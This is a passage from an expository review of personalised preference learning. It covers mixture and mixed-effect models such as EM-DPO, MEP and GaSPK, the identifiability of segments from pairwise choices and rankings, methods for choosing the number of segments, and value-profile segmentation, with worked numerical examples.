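EM can't start with identical segments. If every segment has the same utilities, each user's membership probabilities equal the segments' shares, so all segments receive the same training and stay identical. EM-DPO begins with K copies of the same language model, so it needs another way to make the segments differ. Chidambaram and colleagues use K-means to make the initial assignment, and suggest demographic attributes as an alternative. Attributes would be useful here even if they predict individual choices poorly, because the algorithm can revise the initial assignment.

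The result can also depend on which differences between users the starting values emphasise. Suppose users make ten choices about length and ten about warmth. Half pick short answers with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. Independently, half pick warm answers with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. If the developer fits two segments, dividing users by length gives the highest likelihood, because their choices about length are more consistent.

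But if the starting segments differ mainly in warmth, the algorithm keeps dividing users by warmth. A user's ten choices about warmth almost determine her segment, so her choices about length hardly affect it. Any small difference in length between the segments then shrinks by about two thirds each round. The algorithm has reached a local optimum, where no small change raises the likelihood, although a very different solution would.

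The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. This takes little compute with a table of utilities, but much more when each segment has its own language model. In Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments, one training run took about 15 minutes on eight high-end Nvidia chips. If each of four models needs a run in each of five rounds, EM from a single starting point takes about five hours.

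### The cost of one model per segment

EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of segments, and its computing time grows at least as fast, since more segments may also need more rounds. Developers can reduce both by having the segments' models share most of their parameters. Park and colleagues' method learns one representation of the answers for everyone and fits only a short list of weights for each segment. EM-DPO can share parameters too, although the models then have to be trained together. Sharing makes the models less flexible, because they can't capture a segment's preference about something the shared part doesn't represent.

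Sharing parameters doesn't reduce the number of behaviours to check. In the United States, regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons intended for medical use. Kim and colleagues point out that these requirements make a separate policy for each user hard to deploy, and PREC lets the manufacturer take that burden into account when choosing the number of segments. A manufacturer that can validate only three policies is limited to three segments, even if the users' labels would support five.

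## Combining a segment effect with a personal effect: the electricity-tariff study

A basic mixture model gives every member of a segment the same utilities. Members of a real segment disagree somewhat, so once a user has made many choices, a model should predict better if it also learns how she differs from her segment. In the earlier example with 100 users and correct segments, pulling each user's estimate towards her segment's average, instead of using that average alone, cuts the error after 20 choices from 0.05 to 0.025.

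Peters and Ketter built a model of this kind, the mixed-effect preference model (MEP), for software that decides on a user's behalf, for instance by picking her electricity tariff. MEP infers both the segments and the personal differences from users' choices.

### A segment curve plus a personal curve

In MEP, the utility of option x to user u is a sum of two functions:

$$f_u(x) = s_{z_u}(x) + i_u(x)$$

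Here z_u is the user's segment, s is the utility function that its members share, and i_u is her personal deviation from it.

If tariffs differ only in price, each function is a curve of utility against price. Many choice models assume that the curve is a straight line and estimate only its slope. MEP instead uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Before there are any data, a Gaussian process typically makes smooth curves more probable than jagged ones. Each recorded choice then shifts probability towards the curves that fit it.

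Formally, the utilities at any finite list of prices follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how closely the utilities at two prices x and x′ go together. With the Gaussian kernel that Peters and Ketter used for the personal curves, the correlation is:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

If the length scale ℓ is 2 cents, tariffs 1 cent apart have a correlation of 0.88, and tariffs 4 cents apart have a correlation of 0.14. A choice between tariffs at 10 and 11 cents is therefore useful evidence about a tariff at 12 cents, but not about one at 20 cents.

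To turn utilities into choice probabilities, MEP uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which has much the same S shape as the logistic function:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{f_u(A) - f_u(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

The parameter σ measures the noise in people's choices. The model is probabilistic, so it can handle conflicting choices. Peters and Ketter give the example of a user who generally prefers newer storage technology, such as a floppy disk over a punch card, but picks a recordable DVD over quantum storage. A curve fitted to her choices alone reproduces all of them, but with less certainty about the DVD choice. An agent could ask her to confirm it.

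### Fitting the model

The developer supplies the options' attributes, each user's ID and choices, the number of segments, and the kernel for the segment curves. Expectation-maximisation then fits the model, with the personal curves as an extra unknown. The expectation step computes each user's membership probabilities and now also works out which personal curves would explain what each segment's curve does not. The maximisation step also updates the noise in choices and the kernel parameters of the personal curves. Peters and Ketter usually needed three or fewer rounds of these two steps.

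The choices alone don't determine how to divide utility between the segment curve and the personal curve. If we add a hump to a segment's curve and subtract the same hump from every member's personal curve, the predictions stay the same. The division therefore depends on which curves the Gaussian processes make probable in advance. Peters and Ketter recommend making the segment curves more adaptable, because each one draws on many people's choices.

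MEP keeps a distribution over each personal curve but only a single best estimate of each segment curve. Its predictions about a user therefore ignore uncertainty about her segment's preferences, which could make them overconfident when the segment has few members.

Peters and Ketter's earlier version, HPREF (*Learning sparse heterogeneous user preferences*, 2012), also pooled choices across like-minded users, but it assigned each user to a single segment.

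### A user who could belong to either segment

Peters and Ketter illustrate MEP with three users, two segments and options that have a single attribute between 0 and 1. User 1 generally prefers higher values and user 2 lower ones. User 3 has made only a few choices, which agree with user 1's choices among high values. After one round, user 1 has an 89 percent probability of belonging to one segment, and user 2 has an 84 percent probability of belonging to the other. User 3 has a 62 percent probability of belonging to user 1's segment.

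The model can now use user 1's choices to predict user 3's preferences among low values, where she has made no choices. In the second round, the curve for their shared segment stays hump-shaped, while their personal curves account for more of the differences between them. User 1's personal curve trends upward and user 3's trends downward.

Suppose an agent has to choose a tariff for user 3. Members of the first segment would pick the fixed tariff with probability 0.95, and members of the second with probability 0.20. Leaving aside her personal curve, the probability that she would pick it is 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 0.67. If a wrong tariff costs her $60 and the effort of answering a question is worth $6 to her, the agent should decide alone only when it is at least 90 percent sure, so here it should ask. If both segments would pick the fixed tariff with probability 0.95, the agent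 could choose it without asking or knowing which segment she belongs to.

Peters and Ketter define a user's combined curve as her personal curve plus the curve of her *most probable* segment. An agent that relied on this curve alone would ignore the 38 percent, so it would put the probability at 0.95 instead of 0.67 and sign her up without asking.

### The tariff experiment

Peters and Ketter tested MEP on choices collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid 80 American adults $0.30 each to make ten choices, each between two electricity tariffs. The pairs came from a fixed set of 30, drawn at random from more than 230 tariffs on sale in Austin, Texas, in February 2013. They kept the responses of the 58 people who took at least three minutes and passed the attention checks.

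The tariffs differed in several ways. In one example, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month could pay $106 for fully renewable electricity at a fixed price, with 12 months' notice to cancel. The alternative cost $101 in the first month, but its price could change. It included no renewable electricity and required payment in advance, but the customer could cancel at any time.

The researchers trained each model on up to 70 percent of the choices and tested it on the rest, using ten-fold cross-validation. They compared MEP with a pooled model, which used one Gaussian process for everyone, and with individual models, which used a separate one for each user. With fewer than three choices per user, the individual models did worse than random guessing, which Peters and Ketter attribute to overfitting. The pooled model did much better with few choices but levelled off as more were added.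 MEP matched the pooled model when there were few choices and was significantly more accurate from about three or four choices per user.

The tests used only 580 choices, ten from each of 58 people. The ten cross-validation runs reused the same people, so the error bars are a poor measure of how much the results would change with a new sample. Ten choices per person are also too few to show whether individual models would catch up if each person made more choices.

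### Certainty and handing decisions back

An agent should hand a decision back to the user when its prediction is too uncertain, so Peters and Ketter also scored the models' certainty. A model that gives its prediction a probability of 80 percent scores 0.30 if the prediction is right and −0.30 if it is wrong, because 80 percent is 30 points above an even chance. The certainty score is the average over all test choices and can range from −0.5 to 0.5.

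MEP had the highest score once it had about four or five choices per user. With less data, its score depended on the number of segments, because there were few choices to learn from in each segment.

However, a model can raise this score by being overconfident. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time. If it assigns each prediction a probability of 70 percent, which is accurate, it scores 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. If it always assigns 100 percent instead, it scores 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, but it would never hand a decision back, even though 30 percent of its predictions are wrong.

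Squared error avoids this problem because the honest model would have an average error of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30. A more direct test would check whether about 90 percent of the predictions made with about 90 percent certainty were right. Without such a test, MEP's higher score could partly reflect greater accuracy or overconfidence, so the score doesn't establish that an agent could safely use these probabilities to decide when to ask.

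### Whether the segments helped

MEP was equally accurate with two segments and with five. Peters and Ketter take this as a sign that the developer doesn't need to know the right number of segments. But it could also mean that the segments contributed little and that most of the improvement came from the personal curves.

We could find out by fitting MEP with a single segment, which would leave one shared curve plus a personal curve for each user. This would be partial pooling without any segments. It should also start near the pooled model's accuracy and pull ahead as users make more choices, which is the pattern that MEP showed. The study didn't include this model or several others that would help explain the result:

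| Shared curve | Personal curves | Tested on the tariff choices |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | No | Yes |
| None | Yes | Yes |
| One per inferred segment | Yes | Yes |
| One per inferred segment | No | No |
| One for everyone | Yes | No |
| One per demographic segment | With or without | No |

Peters and Ketter justify inferring segments partly by arguing that demographics are probably too coarse to show which users are like-minded. They could have tested this, because they had asked participants about their demographics and electricity use, but the study includes no demographic model. They do suggest using demographic groups as starting values for the algorithm when such data are available. The studies of offensiveness ratings and AI answers make their argument plausible, but household circumstances could matter more for electricity tariffs than for those judgements.

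*Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) provides some evidence that personal deviations can help without segments. Its model has one common ranking, from which individual users can deviate. In a simulation, the model's test error was 0.095, compared with 0.130 for a pooled ranking. But the simulated users followed the model's own assumptions and made about 300 comparisons each, so the result may not carry over to people who have made four choices. *From Social to Individuals* (2018) uses a similar structure with a common utility function, and also estimates how 21 occupational groups deviate from it, which lets researchers study demographic differences without fitting a separate model for each group.

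### When segment models beat individual ones

Peters and Ketter say that their results confirm a 2006 finding by Tianyi Jiang and Alexander Tuzhilin that predictions are best at the level of segments. But MEP isn't a pure segment model, because it also gives each user a personal curve.

In an earlier working paper, Jiang and Tuzhilin's *Models of Customer Behavior*, the two researchers compared pooled, segment and individual models on much larger datasets. One came from ComScore and covered online purchases, and the other came from Nielsen and covered drinks that families bought in supermarkets. The models predicted details of each purchase, such as its price, product category or day of the week. To form segments, the researchers clustered customers by their demographics and summaries of their past purchases. The table gives the number of statistically significant wins with the clustering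 method that worked best overall:

| Customers | Average purchases | Tests | Individual models better | Segment models better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComScore, most active | 62 | 72 | 22 | 9 |
| ComScore, least active | 11 | 72 | 1 | 37 |
| Nielsen, most active | 186 | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Nielsen, least active | 32 | 45 | 8 | 1 |

Segment models clearly beat individual models only for the ComScore customers with about 11 purchases each. Even that comparison somewhat favours segments, because Jiang and Tuzhilin tried five levels of segmentation and used the best-performing one. Unlike in the tariff study, individual models were never significantly worse than pooled models, but every customer in these datasets had made at least ten purchases.

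Jiang and Tuzhilin also checked whether their clusters did better than random groups of customers. For the least active ComScore customers, the clusters did better in 57 of the 72 tests and worse in none. For the least active Nielsen customers, they did better in only 6 tests and worse in 15. An algorithm can produce segments that are worse than random ones, so developers should include random segments as a control.

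### Finding segments first, then individuals

Marketing researchers have also modeled both segments and the differences between people within them. Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, do this in two stages. Conjoint analysis estimates how much people value each attribute of a product, such as its price or size, by asking them to rate described products or choose between them. The questionnaires are usually short, so researchers have little data about each person.

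In the first stage, person i gets two lists of attribute weights, a personal one β_i and a segment-level one b_i. For ratings, the method looks for the lists that minimise three penalties, which in simplified form are:

$$\sum_i \text{error}_i(\beta_i) + g \sum_i \lVert \beta_i - b_i \rVert^2 + h \sum_{i<k} \lVert b_i - b_k \rVert$$

The first penalty is for predicting people's ratings badly, the second is for personal weights that differ from the segment's, and the third is for differences between people's segment-level weights. The third penalty creates the segments. It uses unsquared distances, so its effect stays equally strong as two people's weights get closer, and it can make them exactly equal. The effect of a squared distance would shrink towards zero, which usually leaves a small gap. People with identical segment-level weights form a segment, and a larger h merges more people into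 shared segments.

The researchers vary the strengths g and h to get several candidate segmentations. In the second stage, they estimate everyone's weights again under each candidate, pulling each person's weights towards those of others in the same segment. They then pick the version that best predicts held-out data.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with a mixture model in which everyone in a segment has the same preferences, a mixture model with variation within segments, and a model with personal differences but no segments. This comparison separates segment and personal effects much better than the tariff study does. Their method predicted well in simulations and on three real datasets. The mixture model with variation within segments did relatively poorly in simulations when there was little data per person or when segment members were very similar. According to Chen and colleagues,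 it often pulled its estimates for individuals towards their segments by the wrong amount, because the researcher sets part of that pull in advance instead of learning it from the data.

### The 2018 successor

MEP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of options a user has compared, so it becomes slow on large datasets. Peters, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2018), in *A scalable preference model for autonomous decision-making*, introduced a faster model called GaSPK. It evaluates trade-offs between options, such as paying 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour for renewable electricity. For a trade-off t, user u's evaluation is a weighted blend of shared functions:

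$$f_u(t) = \sum_c w_{uc}\, f_c(t), \qquad \sum_c w_{uc} = 1$$

A positive value means that the user probably accepts the trade-off. The shared functions might represent frugality or concern for the environment, and a user can have some of both. Users have no separate personal function, so they differ only in their weights.

MEP assumes that each user belongs to one segment. A membership probability of 62 percent expresses uncertainty about which segment that is, and observing more of the user's choices should resolve this uncertainty. Its successor, GaSPK, drops the assumption in theory, since a weight of 0.62 is meant to describe a lasting mixture of tastes.

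The recommended way of estimating the weights partly brings back the assumption that each user belongs to one segment. To save time, GaSPK calculates how probable a user's choices would be under each shared function alone, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is the formula for segment membership in a mixture model with equally large segments. As a user makes more choices, the estimated weights will usually move towards 1 for one function and 0 for the others, even if she has mixed tastes. Peters and colleagues also tested a slower method that fits the weights directly, and found the shortcut about as accurate.

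Peters and colleagues evaluated GaSPK on tariff choices by 61 people, with pairs drawn from 261 tariffs instead of 30. It predicted more accurately than a pooled Gaussian process and a mixed logit model without segments. Its lead over mixed logit could come from its flexible curves as well as from the way it shares data between users. A fairer test would compare GaSPK with an equally flexible model that gives each user a personal curve and pulls it towards the population's. They tried such a model, Hierarchical GP, but numerical errors made it fail on the tariff data.

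The value of personalisation also varied between datasets. For 53 people's choices between cars, the pooled model did well, and personalised models had no clear advantage. For 264 British voters' preferences among political parties, the pooled model did poorly and barely improved with more data.

### The same structure in language models

Developers now use similar combinations to personalise language models. *CARD* (2026) assigns a new user to a cluster that has its own small add-on to the language model. It keeps the add-on fixed and estimates only a list of personal preferences from the user's history. When tested on writing news headlines in a user's style, it scored 0.218 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.178 for the best competing method and 0.146 without personalisation. *P-GenRM* (2026) clusters descriptions of users' preferences into prototypes, which help its reward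 model when a new user has given little feedback.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutor that can answer in six teaching styles. Their method, CODuel, learns a mixture of preference distributions from earlier students' choices. It starts each new student from that mixture and adapts as the student chooses between pairs of answers over 24 questions. On new topics and students, it removed 44 to 48 percent of the avoidable utility loss from showing two styles at random. This was just over half the reduction possible with the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight. A language model simulated the students, so the method has not been tested on the inconsistent choices of real people.

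## When the data can reveal the segments and their number

Predictive accuracy wasn't enough to determine the number of segments in the tariff study, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't always help. If a million users each choose once between A and B and half pick A, they may be two groups with opposite preferences or they may all be indifferent, and data from another million users wouldn't distinguish these cases. Statisticians call segments identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine them uniquely, apart from their numbering, so the segments in this example are not identifiable.

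Asking about many different pairs doesn't fix this if each user still answers only once. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for utilities that are weighted sums of features such as length and warmth. Suppose half the users have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed. If the first answer in a pair has utility d higher than the second for one half, that half chooses it with probability σ(d) and the other half with probability 1 − σ(d). These average to 0.5 whatever d is, so the data look the same for every set of weights.

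The problem remains when the segments are unequal. If the opposed segments hold 60 and 40 percent of users, the first answer wins with probability 0.4 + 0.2σ(d). For every pair, we would get the same probability if 20 percent of users had the majority's weights and the other 80 percent were indifferent. So a developer couldn't tell from these records whether users are split into opposed segments or mostly indifferent.

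If half the users prefer A and half prefer B, a second choice from each user would reveal the split, because more of them would repeat their first choice than indifferent users would. Recovering the exact shares of two segments and their probabilities of choosing A takes at least three choices between A and B from each user. Two segments have three unknowns (one share and two probabilities), and three choices give three independent figures (the shares of users who picked A once, twice and three times). Each further segment adds two unknowns, so it needs at least two more choices per user.

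### What short rankings leave open

Rankings carry more information than single choices, but they can leave the same kind of ambiguity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four options, where each half of the population ranks them from best to worst:

| | Half of the users | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

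In both populations, everyone puts A and B above C and D, half prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer C to D. Rankings of three options can't show this because each leaves out one of the four, so the two populations produce identical data. Rankings of all four options would distinguish the populations, as would two linked choices per user, one between A and B and one between C and D.

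The general results concern the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model builds a ranking from the top down, and at each step it picks one of the remaining options with probability proportional to e raised to its utility:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B} + e^{u_C}} \times \frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_B} + e^{u_C}}$$

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k such models over m options is not identifiable when m is at most 2k − 1. Two segments therefore need at least four options, and four are enough. Three segments need at least six.

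Here, "not identifiable" means only that some sets of segments produce the same rankings as another set, and those sets may be very unusual. Zhao and colleagues also prove that with m ≥ 6 options, almost all sets of k segments are identifiable if k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That allows 2 segments with six options, 6 with eight and 24 with ten.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a 2008 analysis that found four voting blocs in an Irish election dataset with five candidates. The negative result covers this case, and the positive result requires at least six candidates. Another set of blocs may therefore explain the ballots equally well. They don't claim to have found one, but the original analysis gives no reason to think its blocs are unique.

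In a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, models trained on single pairwise choices assigned rankings to three or four segments no better than random guessing, while models trained on longer rankings recovered the segments. Some of the failure with pairwise choices was unavoidable, because a single choice reveals little about who made it. If three segments have unrelated preferences, someone who knew those preferences exactly would still assign only about 58 percent of error-free choices to the right segment. Random guessing would assign 33 percent correctly, so the models trained on pairwise choices had also failed to learn the segments.

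To remedy this, they lengthen each ranking by generating extra answers with a language model and placing them below the answers that people ranked. Tripling the length this way improved performance by 4.6 percent. I would be careful about reading this as a cure for non-identifiability. Their proof covers data in which any answer can be ranked first, whereas the procedure assumes, without asking users, that they would rank every generated answer below the original ones.

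### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that two Bradley–Terry segments are almost always identifiable from unlinked pairwise choices if there are at least five options. This appears to contradict the result about single choices.

They can do this because they assume exactly two segments, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of preferences. Five options form ten pairs, so the data give ten probabilities. Two segments have only nine unknowns, namely four utility gaps each and one share. With four options there would be six probabilities for seven unknowns. (Counting only shows when recovery is hopeless. To show that it works, the researchers had to check with algebra software that the equations have a single solution, apart from swapping the two segments' labels.)

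Exactly opposed segments are among the rare exceptions to this theorem. Segments drawn at random would never be exact opposites, but real ones might be nearly opposite, and distinguishing them from an indifferent population could then take an enormous amount of data.

Chidambaram and colleagues' own solution is to let each user choose among three answers. For example, one population might be split evenly between users who want short, warm answers and users who want long, cold ones, and a second between users who want short, cold answers and users who want long, warm ones. Pairwise choices can't distinguish these populations, because every pair splits 50 to 50 in both. But suppose everyone chooses among a short warm answer, a long cold one and a short cold one, and each feature shifts utility up or down by 1. The short cold answer then wins 12 percent of choices in the first population, where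 it has one of the two features each user wants, and 43 percent in the second, where it is the favourite of half the users.

Jeremy Fox and other economists proved a general version of this in 2012. With unlimited users, one choice per user among three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of feature weights. The theorem assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary freely in every direction, that extreme weights are rare, and that the answers a user sees don't depend on her preferences. It doesn't apply to the four-option example because those options have no known features, so nobody can construct an answer that combines what people like about A with what they like about C.

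| | Data from each user | Assumptions | Are the segments identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice between two | Any distribution of feature weights | No |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice among three | The same, with freely varying features | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | One choice between two | Two segments, five or more shared options | Almost always |
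| Zhao and colleagues | One ranking of m options | k segments | Not always if m ≤ 2k − 1 |

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the three-way format on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, between two or among three phrases describing a person. The table shows how often the models ranked the preferred phrase first:

| | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
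|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two-way choices, looking for segments was on average no more accurate than using the pooled model. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities to 58 percent, which fits the theorem. But a choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, so identifiability may not explain the whole gain. Accuracy still fell far short of the bottom row, but the theorem guarantees success only with unlimited users. The theorem is also only about identifying the segments, and one choice rarely reveals which segment a user belongs to.

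### How many choices each user has to make

The clustering method of Wu and colleagues does assign individual users to segments. With n users, n items and r segments, its guarantee requires each user to make about 256 × r² × (log n)³ comparisons. For 1,200 users, 1,200 items and two segments, that is about 365,000 comparisons per user, or about half of all possible pairs of items. For four segments, it is more than the total number of pairs.

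The 256 is probably far larger than necessary, as constants in such proofs usually are. The r² is more informative because it suggests that doubling the number of segments roughly quadruples the choices needed from each user. In one simulation with 120 users and 120 items, the method estimated utilities well from about 357 comparisons per user, which is still far more than a typical person made in PRISM or Community Alignment.

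A developer might settle for less and try only to rank options by average utility, without finding any segments. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how often each user then has to choose between the same two options. If p is her probability of choosing A, her utility gap is an infinite sum:

$$u_A - u_B = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

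Here pᵏ is the probability that k choices in a row all go to A, so a user who makes d choices provides evidence about only the first d terms. In the earlier population, 75 percent of users mildly prefer A and 25 percent strongly prefer B, and average utility favours B. Averaged over these users, the first term favours A by 0.06. The total doesn't favour B until the eighth term is added, so a method that uses this sum needs eight choices per user to rank B above A.

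Options with closer average utilities need more repetitions, but the number grows only with the logarithm of one over the gap. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate. They also describe a method that draws the number of repetitions at random for each user, which keeps the average number per user constant, though a few users answer many times.

Most existing datasets fall short of even these numbers. LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user. The theory also treats repeated choices as independent, but a person who sees the same two answers eight times will probably just remember what she chose before.

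### Errors that look like a second preference

Inconsistent choices don't have to come from different preferences. People misclick, get bored or misread the question. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes to count an additional preference only if it explains enough choices that would otherwise be errors. The method picks the number of preferences k that minimises:

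$$k + \lambda\,\varepsilon_k$$

where ε_k is the number of choices that even the best set of k preference orderings leaves unexplained. Each new ordering has to explain at least 1/λ more choices to be worth adding.

In Liang's example, diners choose from menus of up to ten main dishes. When frog legs are on the menu, which suggests a skilled chef, they usually order the dish that is hardest to prepare. Otherwise they usually order the easiest. One ordering explains 47 percent of their choices and two explain 93 percent. The third and fourth add about 3 points each. If each new ordering must explain at least another 5 percent of choices, we stop at two, the correct number. Explaining every choice would take six.

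The rule works because a real preference explains many choices at once, while errors are too scattered for any single ordering to explain many of them. Liang proves that, with a suitable λ and enough data, the rule finds the right number of preferences if errors are rare and the preferences differ enough on the menus people see. The guarantee holds for error rates up to about 10 percent with five preferences and about 5 percent with ten.

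This rule works poorly for pairwise choices. Any ordering and its reverse together explain every possible pairwise choice, so the rule can never count more than two preferences. If people share one preference but make errors in 30 percent of their choices, the reverse ordering explains all of the errors, and the rule counts it as a second preference. The developer would have to know the error rate already to see that the second preference isn't real.

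User IDs give better evidence, because someone with a minority preference should show it repeatedly, while accidental errors are spread across all users. But some errors are habitual. A user who always picks the longer answer without reading either one makes the same choices as someone who loves long answers, and I don't see how any amount of choice data alone could distinguish them.

### Choosing the number of segments

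A developer usually fits models with one, two, three or more segments and compares them. The developer can't choose between them by likelihood alone, because adding a segment never lowers the maximum likelihood.

Penalised likelihood lowers a model's score for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, for instance, subtracts (q/2) × log n from the log-likelihood, where q is the number of free parameters and n the number of users. In the earlier example, 1,000 users made three choices each, half of them picking short answers with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.3. A second segment raises the log-likelihood by about 85 and the penalty by 6.9, so the criterion clearly favours two segments. With only 50 users, the gain would be about 4.2 and the added penalty 3.9, so the criterion could favour either one segment or two. The criterion makes little sense when every segment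 has its own language model, because each copy adds billions of parameters and the penalty would far exceed any gain.

Held-out prediction lets the developer choose the number of segments without counting parameters, by keeping the number that best predicts choices hidden from the model. This test directly measures what a personalised assistant needs, but it can't distinguish between segmentations that imply the same data. In the four-option example, both populations would predict held-out rankings of three options equally well, though only one would correctly describe who likes what.

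The developer can also check whether the segments are stable by refitting the model on random samples of the users and seeing whether the same people keep ending up together. If the groups change with every sample, they are probably noise. Wu and colleagues suggest a related shortcut, adding segments one at a time and stopping where the fitted utilities change least. It worked in their simulations with one, two, four and eight segments, though the simulated data really contained those segments.

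### Segments in a population that has none

A clustering algorithm returns as many segments as the developer asks for, even if users vary smoothly. Suppose users' probabilities of choosing short answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough choices per user, an algorithm set to find two segments will cut the population at 0.5. The two segments will account for 75 percent of the variance between users, and the cut will fall in nearly the same place in every large sample. Despite this good fit and stability, a user at 0.49 is much more like one at 0.51 in the other segment than one at 0.05 in her own.

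With three choices per user, the situation is worse. In the evenly spread population, 25 percent of users pick each possible number of short answers, from zero to three. Two equal segments with probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79 produce exactly the same four percentages, so no penalty, prediction test or stability check can distinguish the two populations from such data. A fourth choice separates them slightly, since 20 percent of the evenly spread users would split their choices two and two, compared with 16.7 percent of the segmented users.

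Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but they defend segments as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data. That seems reasonable to me if the aim is to predict choices, but it would be a mistake to treat the number of segments as a fact about the population.

### Learning from anonymous choices

Sometimes a developer has no user IDs, perhaps for privacy reasons. For such data, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes P3L, a method for robots and other systems that control movement. P3L learns a list of numbers describing each recorded movement, and subtracts the rejected movement's list from the chosen one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary, instead of looking for segments. When a new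 user makes some choices, the method uses them to set the weight and sign of each direction for her.

This avoids the problem of opposed halves, since the method doesn't need the number of people on each side. But it also learns little from the crowd. Reversing a choice flips the sign of a difference, which affects the directions only through the average difference. If the crowd is evenly opposed, that average is close to zero, and the method would find nearly the same directions whatever people had chosen. In the anonymous version, the lists of numbers don't depend on the choices either. The directions then mostly describe how the movements vary, and the new user's own answers supply the preferences.

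Kalra and colleagues also built a version that uses IDs. It brings movements that the same person preferred closer together, so a comparison of the two versions shows roughly what anonymity costs. In the kitchen tests, simulated users wanted a robot arm to do one of two, three or four tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle:

| | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
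| **Choices predicted correctly** | | | |
| Pooled model | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| P3L without IDs | 90% | 83% | 72% |
| P3L with IDs | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| **Robot did what the user wanted** | | | |
| Pooled model | 27% | 18% | 0% |
| P3L without IDs | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| P3L with IDs | 83% | 80% | 66% |

When the researchers trained the robot on the learned preferences, the anonymous version did only slightly better than the pooled model and far worse than the version with IDs, even though leaving out the IDs seemed to make predictions only a little less accurate. The developer also still has to choose the number of directions in advance, as with the number of segments in a mixture model.

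## What inferred segments look like and how well they predict

Algorithms that infer segments usually describe each one by its utilities, which may predict choices well even when a developer can't tell from them what the members have in common. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes people in ordinary language instead, so anyone can read what supposedly unites a segment.

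The researchers first had a language model read some of each person's past ratings and write a value profile, a short list of values and beliefs that might explain those ratings. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the best version, was allowed to speculate. One entry for a survey respondent is "Skeptical of government efficiency". The researchers then trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict each person's other ratings from the profile. They trained it on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't do well by recognising individuals.

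### Measuring what a profile reveals

A useful profile makes the ratings that a person really gave more probable under the model. Sorensen and colleagues measure this by the drop in prediction loss, which they call usable information:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_0(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_1(y \mid x, r)\right]$$

Here y is the person's rating of text x, and r is the profile, meaning the information available about the person. p₀ comes from a model trained to predict ratings from the text alone, and p₁ comes from a model that is also given r. If the profile raises the probability of the actual rating from 0.5 to 0.7, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36, so the usable information is 0.33. The usable information is negative if the profile makes predictions worse.

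As a benchmark, the researchers gave the model the past ratings themselves, up to 16 or 32 per person depending on the dataset. On the four large datasets, value profiles kept 71 to 94 percent of the usable information in those ratings.

To form segments, the researchers drew 100 profiles at random as candidates and computed how well each one predicted each person's past ratings. For a given number of segments, they looked for the set of profiles C that minimises

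$$\sum_i \min_{v \in C} \text{loss}_i(v)$$

where loss_i(v) is the total loss on person i's past ratings when the model reads profile v. The search replaces one profile at a time with whichever candidate lowers the sum most, and stops when no replacement helps. A new person joins the segment whose profile best predicts her past ratings. This is hard assignment, with written descriptions in place of utilities. Like PREC, it works even if no two people have rated the same items.

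### How much the segments keep

The table shows the usable information from each kind of description, as a share of what the past ratings provide:

| | Opinion survey | Chatbot safety | Hate speech | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments | 56% | 60% | −5% | 0% |
| Four segments | 69% | 88% | 37% | 20% |
| Eight segments | 77% | 93% | 46% | 23% |
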